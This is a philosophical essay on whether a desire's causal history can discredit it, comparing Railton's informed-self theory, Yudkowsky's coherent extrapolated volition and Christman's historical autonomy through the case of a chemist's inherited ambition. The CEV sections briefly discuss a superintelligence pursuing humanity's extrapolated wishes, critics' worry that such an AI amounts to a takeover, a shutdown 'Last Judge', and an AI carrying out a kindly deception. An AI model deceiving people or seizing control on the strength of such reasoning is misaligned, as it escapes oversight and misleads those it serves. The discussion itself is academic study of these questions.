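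Or the knowledge might weaken the desire, as in Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy. Whether Railton allows this for desires that serve no further end is disputed. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* argues that if A+ differs from A only in information and in skill with means, he must share A's ultimate ends. A commenter replies that so much new information could well change those ends too, and the post's author reports that Railton said much the same when asked. The author still objects that the change might be senseless. If human beings were made so that learning all the facts about snails gave them an ultimate desire to count blades of grass, the author asks why that desire should have any authority. The commenter suggests that Railton could accept that grass-counting would then be in our interest, and add that we have little reason to think we are made like that.

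The worry is less far-fetched for the craving for status. Owen-Plus might lose interest in eminence because he had thought too long about how his ancestors mated. Hubin raised this kind of objection against Brandt, but Railton has a further defence that Brandt lacked. Even if Owen-Plus lost the craving, he would still have to say what he would want if he were in the place of an Owen who had it. He might well want that Owen to keep pursuing prizes, because that Owen would be miserable without any.

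Finally, Owen-Plus may have another desire that opposes the first. The same commenter points out that people who knew everything about themselves would know about the "sketchy nature" of their desire to count grass, and might have other desires that overrode it. If Owen wants his ambitions to come from things he cares about, he may be dismayed to find that his strongest one comes from his ancestors' success with women. Owen-Plus could then want him to lose it because of its origin, even if it never kept him awake.

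This is the most direct way for an origin to matter in Railton's theory, and it depends entirely on the person. Another chemist with the same craving and the same ancestors might be delighted by the connection, and her informed self would then have no such objection. Owen's distaste for inherited ambition also has causes, perhaps including a mentor who thought ambition vulgar. Owen-Plus would know that too, and Railton gives him no rule for deciding which desire has the worse origin. He can only ask which one he would want to have in Owen's place.

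### Learning what suits you

Railton also has a theory of how people come to want what is good for them, which he calls the wants/interests mechanism. In his example, Lonnie gives in and drinks the milk, then feels much worse. Still craving something familiar, he buys and drinks two bottles of 7-Up after seeing it advertised in a shop. His mood improves within a few hours, so he buys more for the evening, and by morning he feels much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up, a local lime soda, or even the mineral water he used to scorn. After several such trips, he has acquired a desire for clear drinks when he feels this way and an aversion to milk.

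Lonnie never learns that he was dehydrated, and may have a superstitious theory about green bottles. But his wants have moved closer to his interests, because he has kept those that led to satisfactory results and lost the rest. Railton thinks something similar must happen to people generally. He argues that we would not have lasted long if we were no more likely to feel well when our essential needs were met. He compares this with the argument that human eyes should be able to detect things the size of our predators, and allows that both arguments have a certain "breezy plausibility".

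The process extends beyond bodily needs. An undergraduate who thinks he is cut out for mathematics may take courses in mathematics and philosophy and find that he prefers philosophy, which suits his aptitudes better. A worker who has just moved from the shop floor into management may become less responsive to grievances than he used to think managers should be. His old workmates may say that the job has corrupted him. On Railton's account, he may have learned what serves his interests in his new role, but not necessarily how to treat people well.

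Learning of this kind is unreliable. People may never have the experiences that would correct them, or the bad results may come too late for them to notice the connection. Culture lets people learn from the lives of others, but it also creates what Railton calls a "vast potential" for instilling wants that go against their interests. He gives the example of a group whose interests a society neglects. Socialization may keep the group's members from experiences that would teach them what they were missing, so they may feel no frustration. Their contentment is then weak evidence that the arrangement is good for them.

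The history of a desire can therefore support it as well as undermine it. Suppose Owen came to value his standing because, over twenty years, he worked better and felt happier whenever colleagues took his results seriously. That history is some evidence that standing is good for him. If he instead got the desire from a television series about Nobel laureates and has never had any standing, its history offers no such evidence. Everyone except Owen-Plus, who already knows Owen's interests, needs evidence of this sort.

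Railton comes closest to a history test when he discusses morality. He writes that we have reason to question a common moral intuition, however firmly we hold it, if processes that tend to take everyone's interests into account play no significant role in explaining it. We can similarly doubt a want if experience of its results has done nothing to shape it. But this is only a reason for doubt, since Tad might have wanted clear fluids by pure luck and they would have done him just as much good.

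### Feedback and selection

The wants/interests mechanism resembles natural selection in some ways. Lonnie tries various drinks, some work better than others, and his habits change accordingly. Nobody has to foresee or understand the outcome. Railton describes the process as "selective retention" of wants.

Learning and selection preserve wants for different reasons, however. Lonnie keeps a want because acting on it leaves him better satisfied, whereas selection can spread a want that satisfies nobody. Learning also happens within one life, so a want that makes Lonnie miserable can fade before his next trip. We therefore have better evidence that a desire is good for its owner if the owner learned it as Lonnie did than if it merely spread.

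But natural selection helped to build the feelings that Lonnie learns from. Railton expects evolution to have favoured creatures that enjoy behaviour that helps them survive and flourish. He thinks this holds even if "flourishing" means only reproductive success, since human beings could hardly have reproduced so well without sociable and psychologically bearable lives. On this view, an evolutionary origin counts slightly in a desire's favour. He adds, however, that most human evolution took place in conditions unlike ours, so what drives people now may differ from what would please them most.

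Sugar is a good example, which Railton discusses in a note. Worldwide consumption rose sharply once factories could produce sugar cheaply, and it has kept rising even in societies that recognise the danger to health. Railton thinks people's liking for the taste isn't enough to explain this. We also need to know how sugar affects bodies like ours, and how production and demand grew together. Experience does little to correct the desire, because the pleasure is immediate and the illness comes decades later.

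Owen's drive might go wrong in the same way if he gets the applause on the evening of the prize but loses his friends over fifteen years. Or it might push him towards something he doesn't much enjoy, in which case he may lose the desire after a few prizes. But if selection has also made high standing feel deeply satisfying, experience will confirm his desire for it. Railton would not regard that as a trick, because the satisfaction would be real. Owen-Plus would count it in favour of eminence, whatever its cause.

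### Whether A+ has a point of view

All this assumes that A+ can form a preference between the lives open to A. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts it. She considers choices between lives that would make us different people, such as a religious life and a secular one. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, contrasts these with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which doesn't change your tastes. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathy for others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is choosing whether to cultivate or stifle certain sensibilities. A normal person has to be sympathetic to appreciate the first life fully, and obtuse to appreciate the second. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

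Sobel (1994) concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. He considers an informed self who lives each of the possible lives in turn. If he remembers the earlier lives, he can't experience the later ones as someone who has lived only once would. If he forgets each life before starting the next, he will make a separate judgement in each, and there is no rule for combining these judgements when they conflict.

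Owen-Plus has to compare a life of eminence with a quiet life in which his inherited craving for eminence has gone. He must feel the craving to know how good eminence is for a man who has it, but he must be free of it to know how peaceful life is without it. If he has the craving when he decides, he will probably find the quiet life dull, and if he has lost it, the prizes will mean little to him. The desire he is supposed to assess therefore influences his assessment, and full information doesn't determine whether he should have it while he decides.

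One reply, which Norlin makes, is that Rosati doesn't show that such an adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Another is that Railton allows for some indecision. If A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, then several lives are equally good for A, and the theory doesn't require one of them to be best. Owen's good may include both eminence and quiet, as alternatives.

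Railton also suggests that we could reach A+ in small steps. We often know how one new belief would change someone's desires, and a long series of such changes might take us to full information. He admits that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the final result, which is a "big 'if'". Order may matter a great deal for Owen. He might find every later fact about prizes faintly ridiculous if he learned about his ancestors first, but find the ancestors amusing if he had already won the prizes.

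A more modest theory might ask for less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisers who know everything about their options, and that she might accept an account based on all that a person is capable of knowing. Owen can understand the ancestral story behind his ambition, so even a limited adviser could take it into account. But Loeb warns against limiting the information to the science of a person's own day, because what is good for people would then depend implausibly on when they lived. A chemist in 1780 could not have learned that natural selection had shaped his ambition. Even if that knowledge would have turned him against the ambition, it would still count towards his good under this limit, while an identical ambition in Owen might not.

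Rosati's other objection is that people may not care what their informed selves want. A woman who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to see how much it hurts them. Her informed self would need that empathy to grasp the facts, and would want her to stop. But if she doesn't share that concern, it's unclear why she should listen. Norlin's comparison is that someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants it. Rosati concludes that full-information theories break the connection between people's good and what they are able to care about.

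Her critics question whether the connection must be so tight. Sarch (2011) examines five arguments she gives for requiring it and concludes that none succeeds. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of what moves them, so an adviser who appeals to those ideals isn't a stranger. Rosati herself, as Shemmer reports, grants that the informed view can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made us seek it. Owen has such a concern if the ancestral story bothers him, but he has less reason to consult Owen-Plus about it if it merely entertains him.

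### What A+ can justify

Shemmer sets aside Sobel's and Rosati's objections and asks what A+ could reasonably want for A. Since A+ needs some standard for his advice, Shemmer proposes that A+ should want A to have only desires that would be rational for A to adopt on learning that A+ wants him to. A need not understand the justification himself, but someone he has good reason to trust must be able to understand it. Otherwise, Shemmer thinks, A+ would be imposing the desires on A.

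This standard excludes more than one might expect. Suppose A has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and A+ tries vanilla and prefers it. Tasting vanilla caused A+'s preference but gave him no reason he could pass on to A, because vanilla isn't a means to anything A already wants. A+ can justify his advice only with information that others could check and that bears on aims A has or should have.

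Shemmer then describes a man who hates gay people. His informed self spends two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, comes to respect him, and wants to move to San Francisco. The informed self thinks the actual man's bigoted upbringing is holding back his happiness, and most readers will agree. But the actual man could only conclude that the island had driven his informed self insane. By Shemmer's standard, the informed self therefore can't reasonably want him to change. So the hatred stays, even though the informed self knows exactly how the upbringing produced it. Shemmer takes the case to show that we must give up either Railton's analysis or our intuitions about what is good for such a man.

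Railton could reject the standard, since nothing in his definition requires A to accept or even hear the advice of A+. Lonnie-Plus could be right about the milk even if Lonnie never believed him. But rejecting the standard creates a problem in Shemmer's reverse case, where a gay man's informed self has come to find him disgusting. If anything A+ wants for A counts, so do wants that come from that disgust. Railton's instruction to imagine being in A's actual condition should help, because in that condition A+ would have the gay man's own affections, but only as far as A+ can leave his own feelings behind. Railton has said that A+ may not be able to do so.

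By Shemmer's standard, the ancestral story could hardly ever count against Owen's desire. Anyone can check the story, but it has no bearing on how Owen can achieve his aims, unless one of them is to be free of desires with causes like that.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a difficulty about intrinsic interests in general. David is miserable in a foreign country and thinks of turning on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how, if listening to music is good for David in itself, we could tell that his informed self would want him to go to the festival. If only the informed David could know, Zhuang argues, then David's good rests on an unexplained personal preference and the theory is circular. If we infer it from David's present love of music, then his good depends on his state of mind, though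 Railton had promised an account independent of it. If we infer it from the music-lover he would become, the actual David may have no feeling for music, and so no reason to care.

Railton has answers to the first two complaints. The facts about David's constitution would make music good for him even if nobody could discover them. Railton also did not promise that people's interests would be independent of their psychology. He compares interests to weight and income, which depend partly on what people have wanted and chosen, but not on what they believe their weight and income to be. So Owen's inherited craving can be among the facts that make eminence good for him, simply because it is part of his constitution.

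Zhuang's last complaint is harder to answer. Suppose Owen-Plus no longer cares about eminence and wouldn't want Owen to. Why should Owen, who still cares about it, be moved by that? Railton expects that people who became vividly convinced that full reflection didn't support a desire would feel this as a consideration against acting on it. He concedes that perhaps neither reason nor logic requires this adjustment, and that it might be "merely psychological". If Owen didn't feel this, he would have made no mistake in reasoning, but on Railton's account eminence would still not be good for him.

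## Coherent extrapolated volition: desires people would want counted

Railton imagines one informed person advising his uninformed self. In coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, Yudkowsky asks what all living people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. He leaves the answer to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky thought that programmers who tried to write down the correct moral principles for it would get some of them wrong, and that humanity could be stuck with the mistakes. So he wanted them to program a method of finding out what humanity would want. If people would prefer a different method, the AI should switch to it.

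Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision to take box A, which he wrongly believes holds a diamond, from his volition, which is to take the box that does hold it. Finding someone's volition can take much more than correcting one belief. The AI would use a model of the person's mind to estimate what he would think if he learned many new facts, reflected for a year, or spent another fifty years growing up. Yudkowsky regarded the proposal as unfinished and said in the essay that parts of it were already obsolete. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, describes CEV as too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI, though it might suit a second.

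Yudkowsky sums up CEV as what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer, and were "more the people we wished we were". The AI acts only where these improved wishes converge and agree, and it extrapolates and interprets them the way people themselves wish. We can ask whether each condition could remove a desire because of its cause.

### Knowing more and thinking faster

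Under the condition that we "knew more", an extrapolated Owen would know the causes of his desire, including his ancestors' mating success and anything in his childhood that made him crave attention. But knowledge alone removes only the desires that depend on ignorance or error, such as Fred's wish for box A. If Owen learns all this and still wants eminence as much as before, this condition does not remove his craving.

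Thinking faster includes thinking better. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Arbital's account also includes the chance to consider more arguments. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. More thought could also restore a desire. If the ancestral explanation of his ambition had put Owen off it, he might recover it on realising that love for one's children has a similar history.

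The Arbital restatement lists self-knowledge separately. Suppose someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes his motives are kind. A printout of his emotions would show a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and seeing it would change his mind. Here, learning the cause of a desire does remove it. But the campaigner presumably wanted his motives to be kind. Someone who knew all along that he was acting out of spite, and enjoyed it, would learn nothing from the printout.

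### Fred and Steve

In a more serious case, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Nobody would be helping Fred by killing Steve for him. Yudkowsky then imagines that Fred does decide to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can read the mind of Fred, who wants to kill Steve. From the history of Fred's mind, the AI learns that he wants this because he hates Steve, and that his other reasons are rationalizations. But Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger over the years, even after he realised that celestial beings are a myth. The AI works out that if Fred hated less, he would reject the plan and be horrified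 by his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

The history matters because it shows that Fred's stated reason is not his real one. If he were acting to protect Steve's victims, his objection to killing from hatred would not apply. But the history would not discredit the desire if Fred had no such objection. Another man, Frank, might hate Steve just as much and consider hatred an excellent reason to kill. If an AI showed him a similar history, he would see nothing wrong with it. The man in Shemmer's example who hates gay people is like Frank, unless he also wishes he hated less.

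Fred's aspirations also justify reducing his hatred in the AI's model of him. He wishes to be free of it, so what he would think without it is some evidence of what he wants. If an AI reduced a mother's love in its model of her, the modeled mother might lose interest in her children, but we wouldn't infer that the real mother didn't want them to thrive, because she has no wish to love them less. Brandt's procedure, by contrast, would only confront Fred with the facts, and his hatred might survive them.

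Hatred is also the motive behind Fred's plan now. Yudkowsky doesn't consider where the hatred came from, and the argument works whether Steve stole Fred's canoe or people evolved to hate their rivals. Owen would be in a similar position if he said he wanted eminence so that people would adopt his method of purifying water, but would lose interest in the water if someone else got the credit. He might well think vanity a poor reason for wanting a prize. His ancestors' success with women is a more remote cause of his craving, and isn't one of his motives, even a hidden one. To exclude the craving because of that cause, Owen would need a separate objection to having desires with that kind of origin.

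Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we wish we were. He thinks that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would treat Fred's regret after losing his hatred the same way as his regret after opening an empty box. However, a thorough enough modification could make someone regret almost anything, so it matters who chooses the modification. Arbital leaves open which parts of the self should control the others. Owen's embarrassment might lead him to remove his ambition, for example, but his ambition could equally lead him to remove his embarrassment.

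Another of Yudkowsky's conditions, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", lets people exclude a desire more directly. Before working out what Fred's volition supports, the AI checks whether he wants each desire included. Owen could exclude his craving because of its evolutionary history or because it keeps him awake, or he could keep it. The condition excludes a desire because of its origin only if the person would.

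### Which future changes count

People who knew more and lived longer would also acquire new desires, some of them from bad influences. Yudkowsky wants the AI to model people growing up together rather than making decisions in isolation, partly because company can make people kinder. But he adds that humanity's CEV may judge some "memetic dynamics", the ways ideas spread between people, as not worth extrapolating. His example is the search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Suppose years of watching such a show would make Owen want to humiliate his rivals on camera. If people would want that influence left out, the AI's model of Owen never acquires the desire.

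This is close to a history test because it rejects some ways of forming desires, but people themselves decide which ones. In Arbital's account, the AI's designers set more of the standard. They can't just have the AI predict what a civilization will think in a thousand years, because by then everyone might have accidentally put themselves in a blissful stupor while modifying their brains. They need to specify which kinds of change are improvements, such as learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

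A similar question arises for one person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2012) compares CEV with the full-information theories that Rosati calls "Ideal Advisor" theories, including Brandt's and Railton's. To answer Sobel's objections, it suggests simulating several versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a parliament. One reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person if it isn't acceptable as the final way to settle conflicts between people.

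Yudkowsky, commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, doubts that an adviser should adopt the desires of every life he considers. If Yudkowsky were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat the overpowering desire it would create as a reason to give it to him. He suggests that his volition should reflect how good possible futures are by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he would acquire later.

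This suggestion gives present desires an advantage over future ones. Owen's craving for eminence is already among the values by which he judges his possible futures, while a craving for heroin would need his approval by those values. Two desires with equally bad causes could therefore be treated differently because he had one of them first. Yudkowsky explains that extrapolation has to start "from the foothills of your current self". That is a good reason to consult Owen's present values, but it doesn't show that their origins are better than those of the values he would acquire. Owen can exclude desires he already has, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it.

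### Explaining a value without discrediting it

Yudkowsky also thinks that moral statements have causes, as everything else does, and that this takes nothing away from their force. When someone says we should care about XYZ, a human brain produced the statement, and there is a physical explanation of why they said it. "This does not devalue XYZ," he writes.

This is compatible with his treatment of Fred if a cause discredits a desire only when the person, on reflection, objects to that cause. The AI looks into the causes of Fred's moral statement that someone needs to stop Steve, and then disregards it. The statement is discredited because hatred moved Fred to make it and he objects to killing from hatred. Merely having a cause can't count against it, because Fred's belief that hatred is a bad reason to kill has causes too.

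Desires that depend on mistakes are an exception. Fred stops wanting box A once he knows where the diamond is, whether or not he minds having desires that came from bad guesses. Whether people mind the origin of a desire matters if the desire remains after they have corrected their mistakes, as Owen's craving might.

On this reading, no cause inherently discredits a desire. Owen might accept a desire he inherited from his ancestors and reject one that an advertising agency gave him, or the reverse. He could be mistaken through ignorance or poor reasoning, but not by objecting to the wrong causes. This view may be too tolerant. If the agency had also taught him to be grateful for advertisements, he might not object to its influence, and CEV would have to rely on further knowledge or reflection to change his attitude.

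Yudkowsky treats evolved values in the same way. He wants to protect human qualities such as sexuality, sociality, naughtiness and "juvenile mischief", as well as compassion and fairness, and he doesn't ask which of them helped our ancestors reproduce. He worries more about leaving values out. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI that served only ten of them might keep people safe but take away their liberty.

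He does sometimes cite evolution as a reason for distrust. He warns people not to guess too freely what their friends would want, partly because of our "evolved tendency" to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He also says that screaming about politics feels like progress because our psychology evolved for tribes of two hundred. In both cases, evolution helps explain why we misjudge facts, such as what would help a friend or what an argument can achieve. He doesn't conclude that helping friends or being heard has no value. Similarly, Owen may feel that a snub at a conference threatens everything he has, as it might have in a small ancestral band. Learning why he feels this way could correct his estimate of the danger without removing his desire for standing.

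### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three problems that extrapolated wishes can have. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when you might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to your present self, and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. You would readily agree with a wish at a short distance, need a long education before one at a medium distance seemed obvious in retrospect, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

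Fred's change of mind about Steve is at a medium distance, and Owen's might be at a shorter one. Owen would readily agree to leave the craving out if he already wishes he cared less about prizes, but he might need years of argument if he is proud of the craving. His wish for eminence would be muddled if he would despise himself for winning a prize and sulk if he lost. His considered attitude would have a lot of spread if it depended on which colleagues he happened to meet.

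Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be more cautious about promoting things than about preventing them, especially at a distance. Suppose there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand. He thinks the AI should probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but shouldn't fill our lives with them. By the same rule, a much wiser version of Owen could more easily warn him against ruining a friendship for a prize than prescribe him a life of contemplation. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky removed these rules from the starting procedure, or at least doubted that they belonged there, because they might make it too hard for people to agree on better ones.

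He sets a stricter limit for human helpers. If Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles the matter. Owen's sister may tell him about his ancestors, but if he still wants the prize, she shouldn't turn it down on his behalf.

### Which question comes first

The AI has to know which desires Fred wants included before it can extrapolate his volition. But Fred would answer better once he knew more, including what led to his plan to kill Steve. Yudkowsky says the procedure must not be circular. "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier," he writes, using a nonsense word for any supposed improvement. The AI can instead ask how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster. It can then ask this wiser Fred to define wisdom again, repeating the process until the answers stop changing.

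The outcome may depend on where the AI starts. Suppose it first asks the present Owen whether to count his craving, and he says yes. It then extrapolates him with the craving intact, and the well-informed, ambitious Owen it arrives at approves of that answer. Suppose instead that it starts with his wish to be less anxious and reduces the craving before asking. This calmer Owen says the craving shouldn't count. Both results are stable under further reflection, and each Owen believes the AI asked its questions in the right order.

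Yudkowsky admits that something like this could happen to humanity as a whole. Satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", end points that are each best by their own standards, or they might all lead to much the same one. The AI could compare the end points to see whether one obviously stood out. If none did, Yudkowsky would accept any that gave people a good place to live.

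He would also let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced nothing coherent. In Owen's case, either order would produce a coherent answer, so the result would depend on which one the programmers put first. Railton can accept a tie between two lives, but the two extrapolated Owens disagree about whether a desire counts at all, and calling it a tie wouldn't satisfy either of them.

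The choice of procedure is therefore substantive, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes CEV as combining the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species, the sets of values people might settle on after reflection. The economist Robin Hanson replied that even a very abstract love is still a love, and that many people would see an AI built to serve it as an attempt to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to divide a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie. This is a fair defence of consulting everyone, but it doesn't settle whether to ask people which of their desires they endorse or to test how they acquired those desires.

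### When people's wishes conflict

Some desires could have little influence on CEV even if their owners endorsed them. Yudkowsky wants the AI to act on coherent wishes, meaning those that many people hold strongly and few strongly oppose. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out because each side's wishes oppose the other's, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone.

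The same reasoning applies to status. Owen and his fellow chemists each want to stand above the others. An AI can't satisfy all of these wishes, so it might do nothing to promote anyone's rank, even if they were all happy to be ambitious. The wishes would cancel because their aims conflict, whatever caused them. This wouldn't mean that eminence was bad for Owen, and he could still pursue it himself.

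People's extrapolated volitions could also agree on something cruel. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20 per cent of people are kind, or would become kind on extrapolation. The rest wouldn't vote to send themselves to hell, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them. They might also vote to exclude the kind minority from future decisions. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to build in a safeguard against it. A programmer who told the AI to extrapolate compassion and ignore hatred would be relying on his own judgement that compassion is better. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate everyone's capacity to make that judgement, through their wish to be better people.

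Yudkowsky would let the programmers, or a "Last Judge" they appoint, switch the AI off before it acts. They might then start again from an idealized human being with a push towards altruism, but he would allow only about three attempts. He guesses that most people wish to be better, though he calls his reasoning for this worthless. If he is wrong, an endorsement test offers no further protection, because a cruel majority who learned exactly how they had come to enjoy cruelty, and didn't mind, would still want their desire for it counted.

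Arbital gives some reason to hope that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals could prevent it, since most people would gain little from it in a world with superintelligence. But in 2023 Yudkowsky added a note accepting Thomas Cederborg's objection that some ways of combining wishes give the malicious too much power. In a parliamentary model that Nick Bostrom proposed, people compare any deal with what would happen if one of them, picked at random, became dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as heaven would be good. Even if all the other possible dictators would create a heaven, the expected value of picking at random is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is slightly worse than nothing, so the others would do better to give the malicious group all the resources in return for a promise to leave them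 alone. Yudkowsky rejects this starting point for negotiation, and adds that humans with their present abilities probably shouldn't try to implement CEV anyway.

### The forager who might have been a mathematician

The blog post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* questions whether people have a volition to extrapolate. It describes a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill a lot of animals and become chief. In other circumstances, he might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. He would hold each set of values in some situation, and according to the post, neither is what he "really" wants. Learning more also changes his circumstances, and may replace his goals instead of helping him achieve them.

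One commenter replies that an extrapolated self, like Railton's A+, says what his earlier self should want, not what he wants now. You can recommend a film to someone even if you have no desire to watch it again. Another argues that if what people want depends on many circumstances, there can still be an answer, though it will be complicated. These replies are persuasive up to a point, but the mathematician's advice might differ from another possible self's. The post also gives no special reason to doubt the forager's wish to be chief, because the mathematician's curiosity depends on circumstances just as much. A third commenter suggests that a mathematician may want status from publishing, in which case a different upbringing might change what people compete at more than whether they compete.

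In another comment, someone imagines humans designing a paradise for dogs and removing the dominance hierarchy from their psychology. The dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards, but the commenter admits that the plan disregards what dogs want, including being the alpha dog. Someone warns in reply against confusing what a person wouldn't complain about afterwards with what they would willingly choose. An AI might likewise remove Owen's craving and leave him perfectly content, but his contentment wouldn't show that he had wanted the craving gone. Fred's horror at his old plan is better evidence of what he wanted, because he already hoped to stop hating.

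### Alternatives from 2026

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats finding out where human values come from as a first step towards aligning AI with them. Under CEV, the AI could discover those origins itself, and people's extrapolated reactions would determine whether the origins mattered. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) rejects the idea that human values define a unique, unchanging target. It separates the problem of choosing a target from the problems of discovering what people want and coping with changes in what they want. CEV tries to handle all three problems by extrapolation, but extrapolation could have several stable end points, which may leave some of the choice to the programmers.

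Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish as well as to avoid harming them. They think that what makes a good life may vary with culture, individual development and circumstances, so an AI shouldn't impose one ideal of it. They want individuals and communities to choose their own goals, and to authorise an AI to help them align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals. If Owen wanted to care less about prizes, he could ask for help with that. This is still an endorsement test, but the actual Owen applies it, so nobody has to guess what an idealized version of him would want. But it leaves him with any mistakes he would have corrected if he had known more.

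Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, depart further from CEV. They claim that evolution and culture shaped human values for short-term survival and tribal cohesion, not for the flourishing of large technological societies. They also worry about values that help preserve the conditions that produced them. In surveys from Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said getting a job through personal connections was common. Kazeev and Phan consider such practices a rational response to corrupt institutions, but think an AI that adopted them would help keep the institutions corrupt.

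Yet they don't propose to test values by their origins. They would require AI systems to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, because they think almost any set of goals depends on these things. They object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because what people would want remains the final standard. If idealized people approved of a kindly deception, an AI following CEV would carry it out. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the AI to tell Owen that his work was more famous than it was, even if he and everyone else would, on reflection, have wanted him to believe it.

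## The rival view: judge the process that formed the desire

Railton lets a person's informed self decide whether a desire should count, and Yudkowsky lets people decide which influences on them to leave out. But a thorough enough upbringing can shape people's standards along with their desires, so that they approve of those desires on reflection. Some philosophers conclude that we must also judge the process that formed a desire, even if the person who has it is content to keep it.

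### A girl schooled in subservience

Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, describes a woman who grew up with loving parents in a culture that expected women to obey men. Her parents forbade her to talk to a local minority who thought differently or to play with their children. From an early age she went to a special school, where teachers gave daily lessons in female subservience and severely punished girls who showed signs of independent thinking. She is now a wife who eats what the men and boys leave. She is malnourished, exhausted and often lonely, but she believes that a woman should live under her husband's authority, and she wants to live that way.

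Suppose she learns all the facts, including what her life would be like elsewhere. Hawkins allows that this could change her mind if her commitment depended entirely on a false factual belief, such as that women are less intelligent than men. She might also discover that she can't have both a subservient life and a pleasant one. But if her commitment is deep enough, she may give up the pleasant one. Her desire to obey then passes a survival test, and it also passes an endorsement test, because her informed self would judge the desire by the values she learned at school.

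Brandt had trouble with desires that resist extinction, but a compulsive drinker may at least wish that his craving would go away. This woman doesn't wish that, and however well informed she becomes, she finds nothing wrong with her desire. Yet it is hard to believe that her teachers could determine what is good for her by starting early and punishing her harshly. If we want to disregard the desire, the obvious reason is what happened at the school.

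### Christman's three conditions

John Christman begins *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) by observing that judgements about people's welfare presuppose that their preferences are in some sense their own. He also accepts that everyone's values come from outside influences, so he needs to distinguish influences that leave a desire a person's own from those that don't. Christman calls a person autonomous relative to a desire if the desire meets three conditions, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993).

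The first condition is that the person did not resist the desire developing while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended. Owen probably never noticed himself becoming ambitious, so we have to ask whether he would have tried to stop it if he had watched it happening at fifteen. Perhaps he would have seen that he was competing for the attention of parents who hardly noticed him, and found this humiliating. In that case he is not autonomous relative to his ambition, even if he is proud of it at fifty.

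The second condition is that the lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. People who acquire a desire under hypnosis don't resist it, but they can't reflect on what is happening. We then have to ask whether they would have resisted if they had been able to reflect.

The third condition is that the reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception. If the young Owen had welcomed his ambition only because he told himself that it was a love of chemistry, the fact that he welcomed it would not count. Mele points out that this condition applies only to reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

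Christman consults people as they were when a desire was forming, so he can reject a desire that they now endorse. But Hawkins thinks the schoolgirl might not have objected to her lessons before they took hold, even if she had reflected without fear of punishment. She trusted her parents and teachers. She would have objected to one-sided teaching, or to being kept away from the neighbours, only if she already valued open inquiry, and nobody had taught her to. Christman could reply that her values are therefore her own. Hawkins doesn't need to deny this, because she thinks the woman is misjudging what is good for her either way.

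### How Christman revised them

*Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman's reply to Mele, extended the test from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states. Christman also admitted that two problems remained. The first is that what someone would have done on reflection could depend on irrelevant accidents. The second is that people may hate how they acquired a trait but love having it, as he might love being able to play the piano but hate his "crotchety old teacher" and the teacher's techniques. A pupil who would have resisted the lessons seems to fail the 1991 test, even if he is glad he can play.

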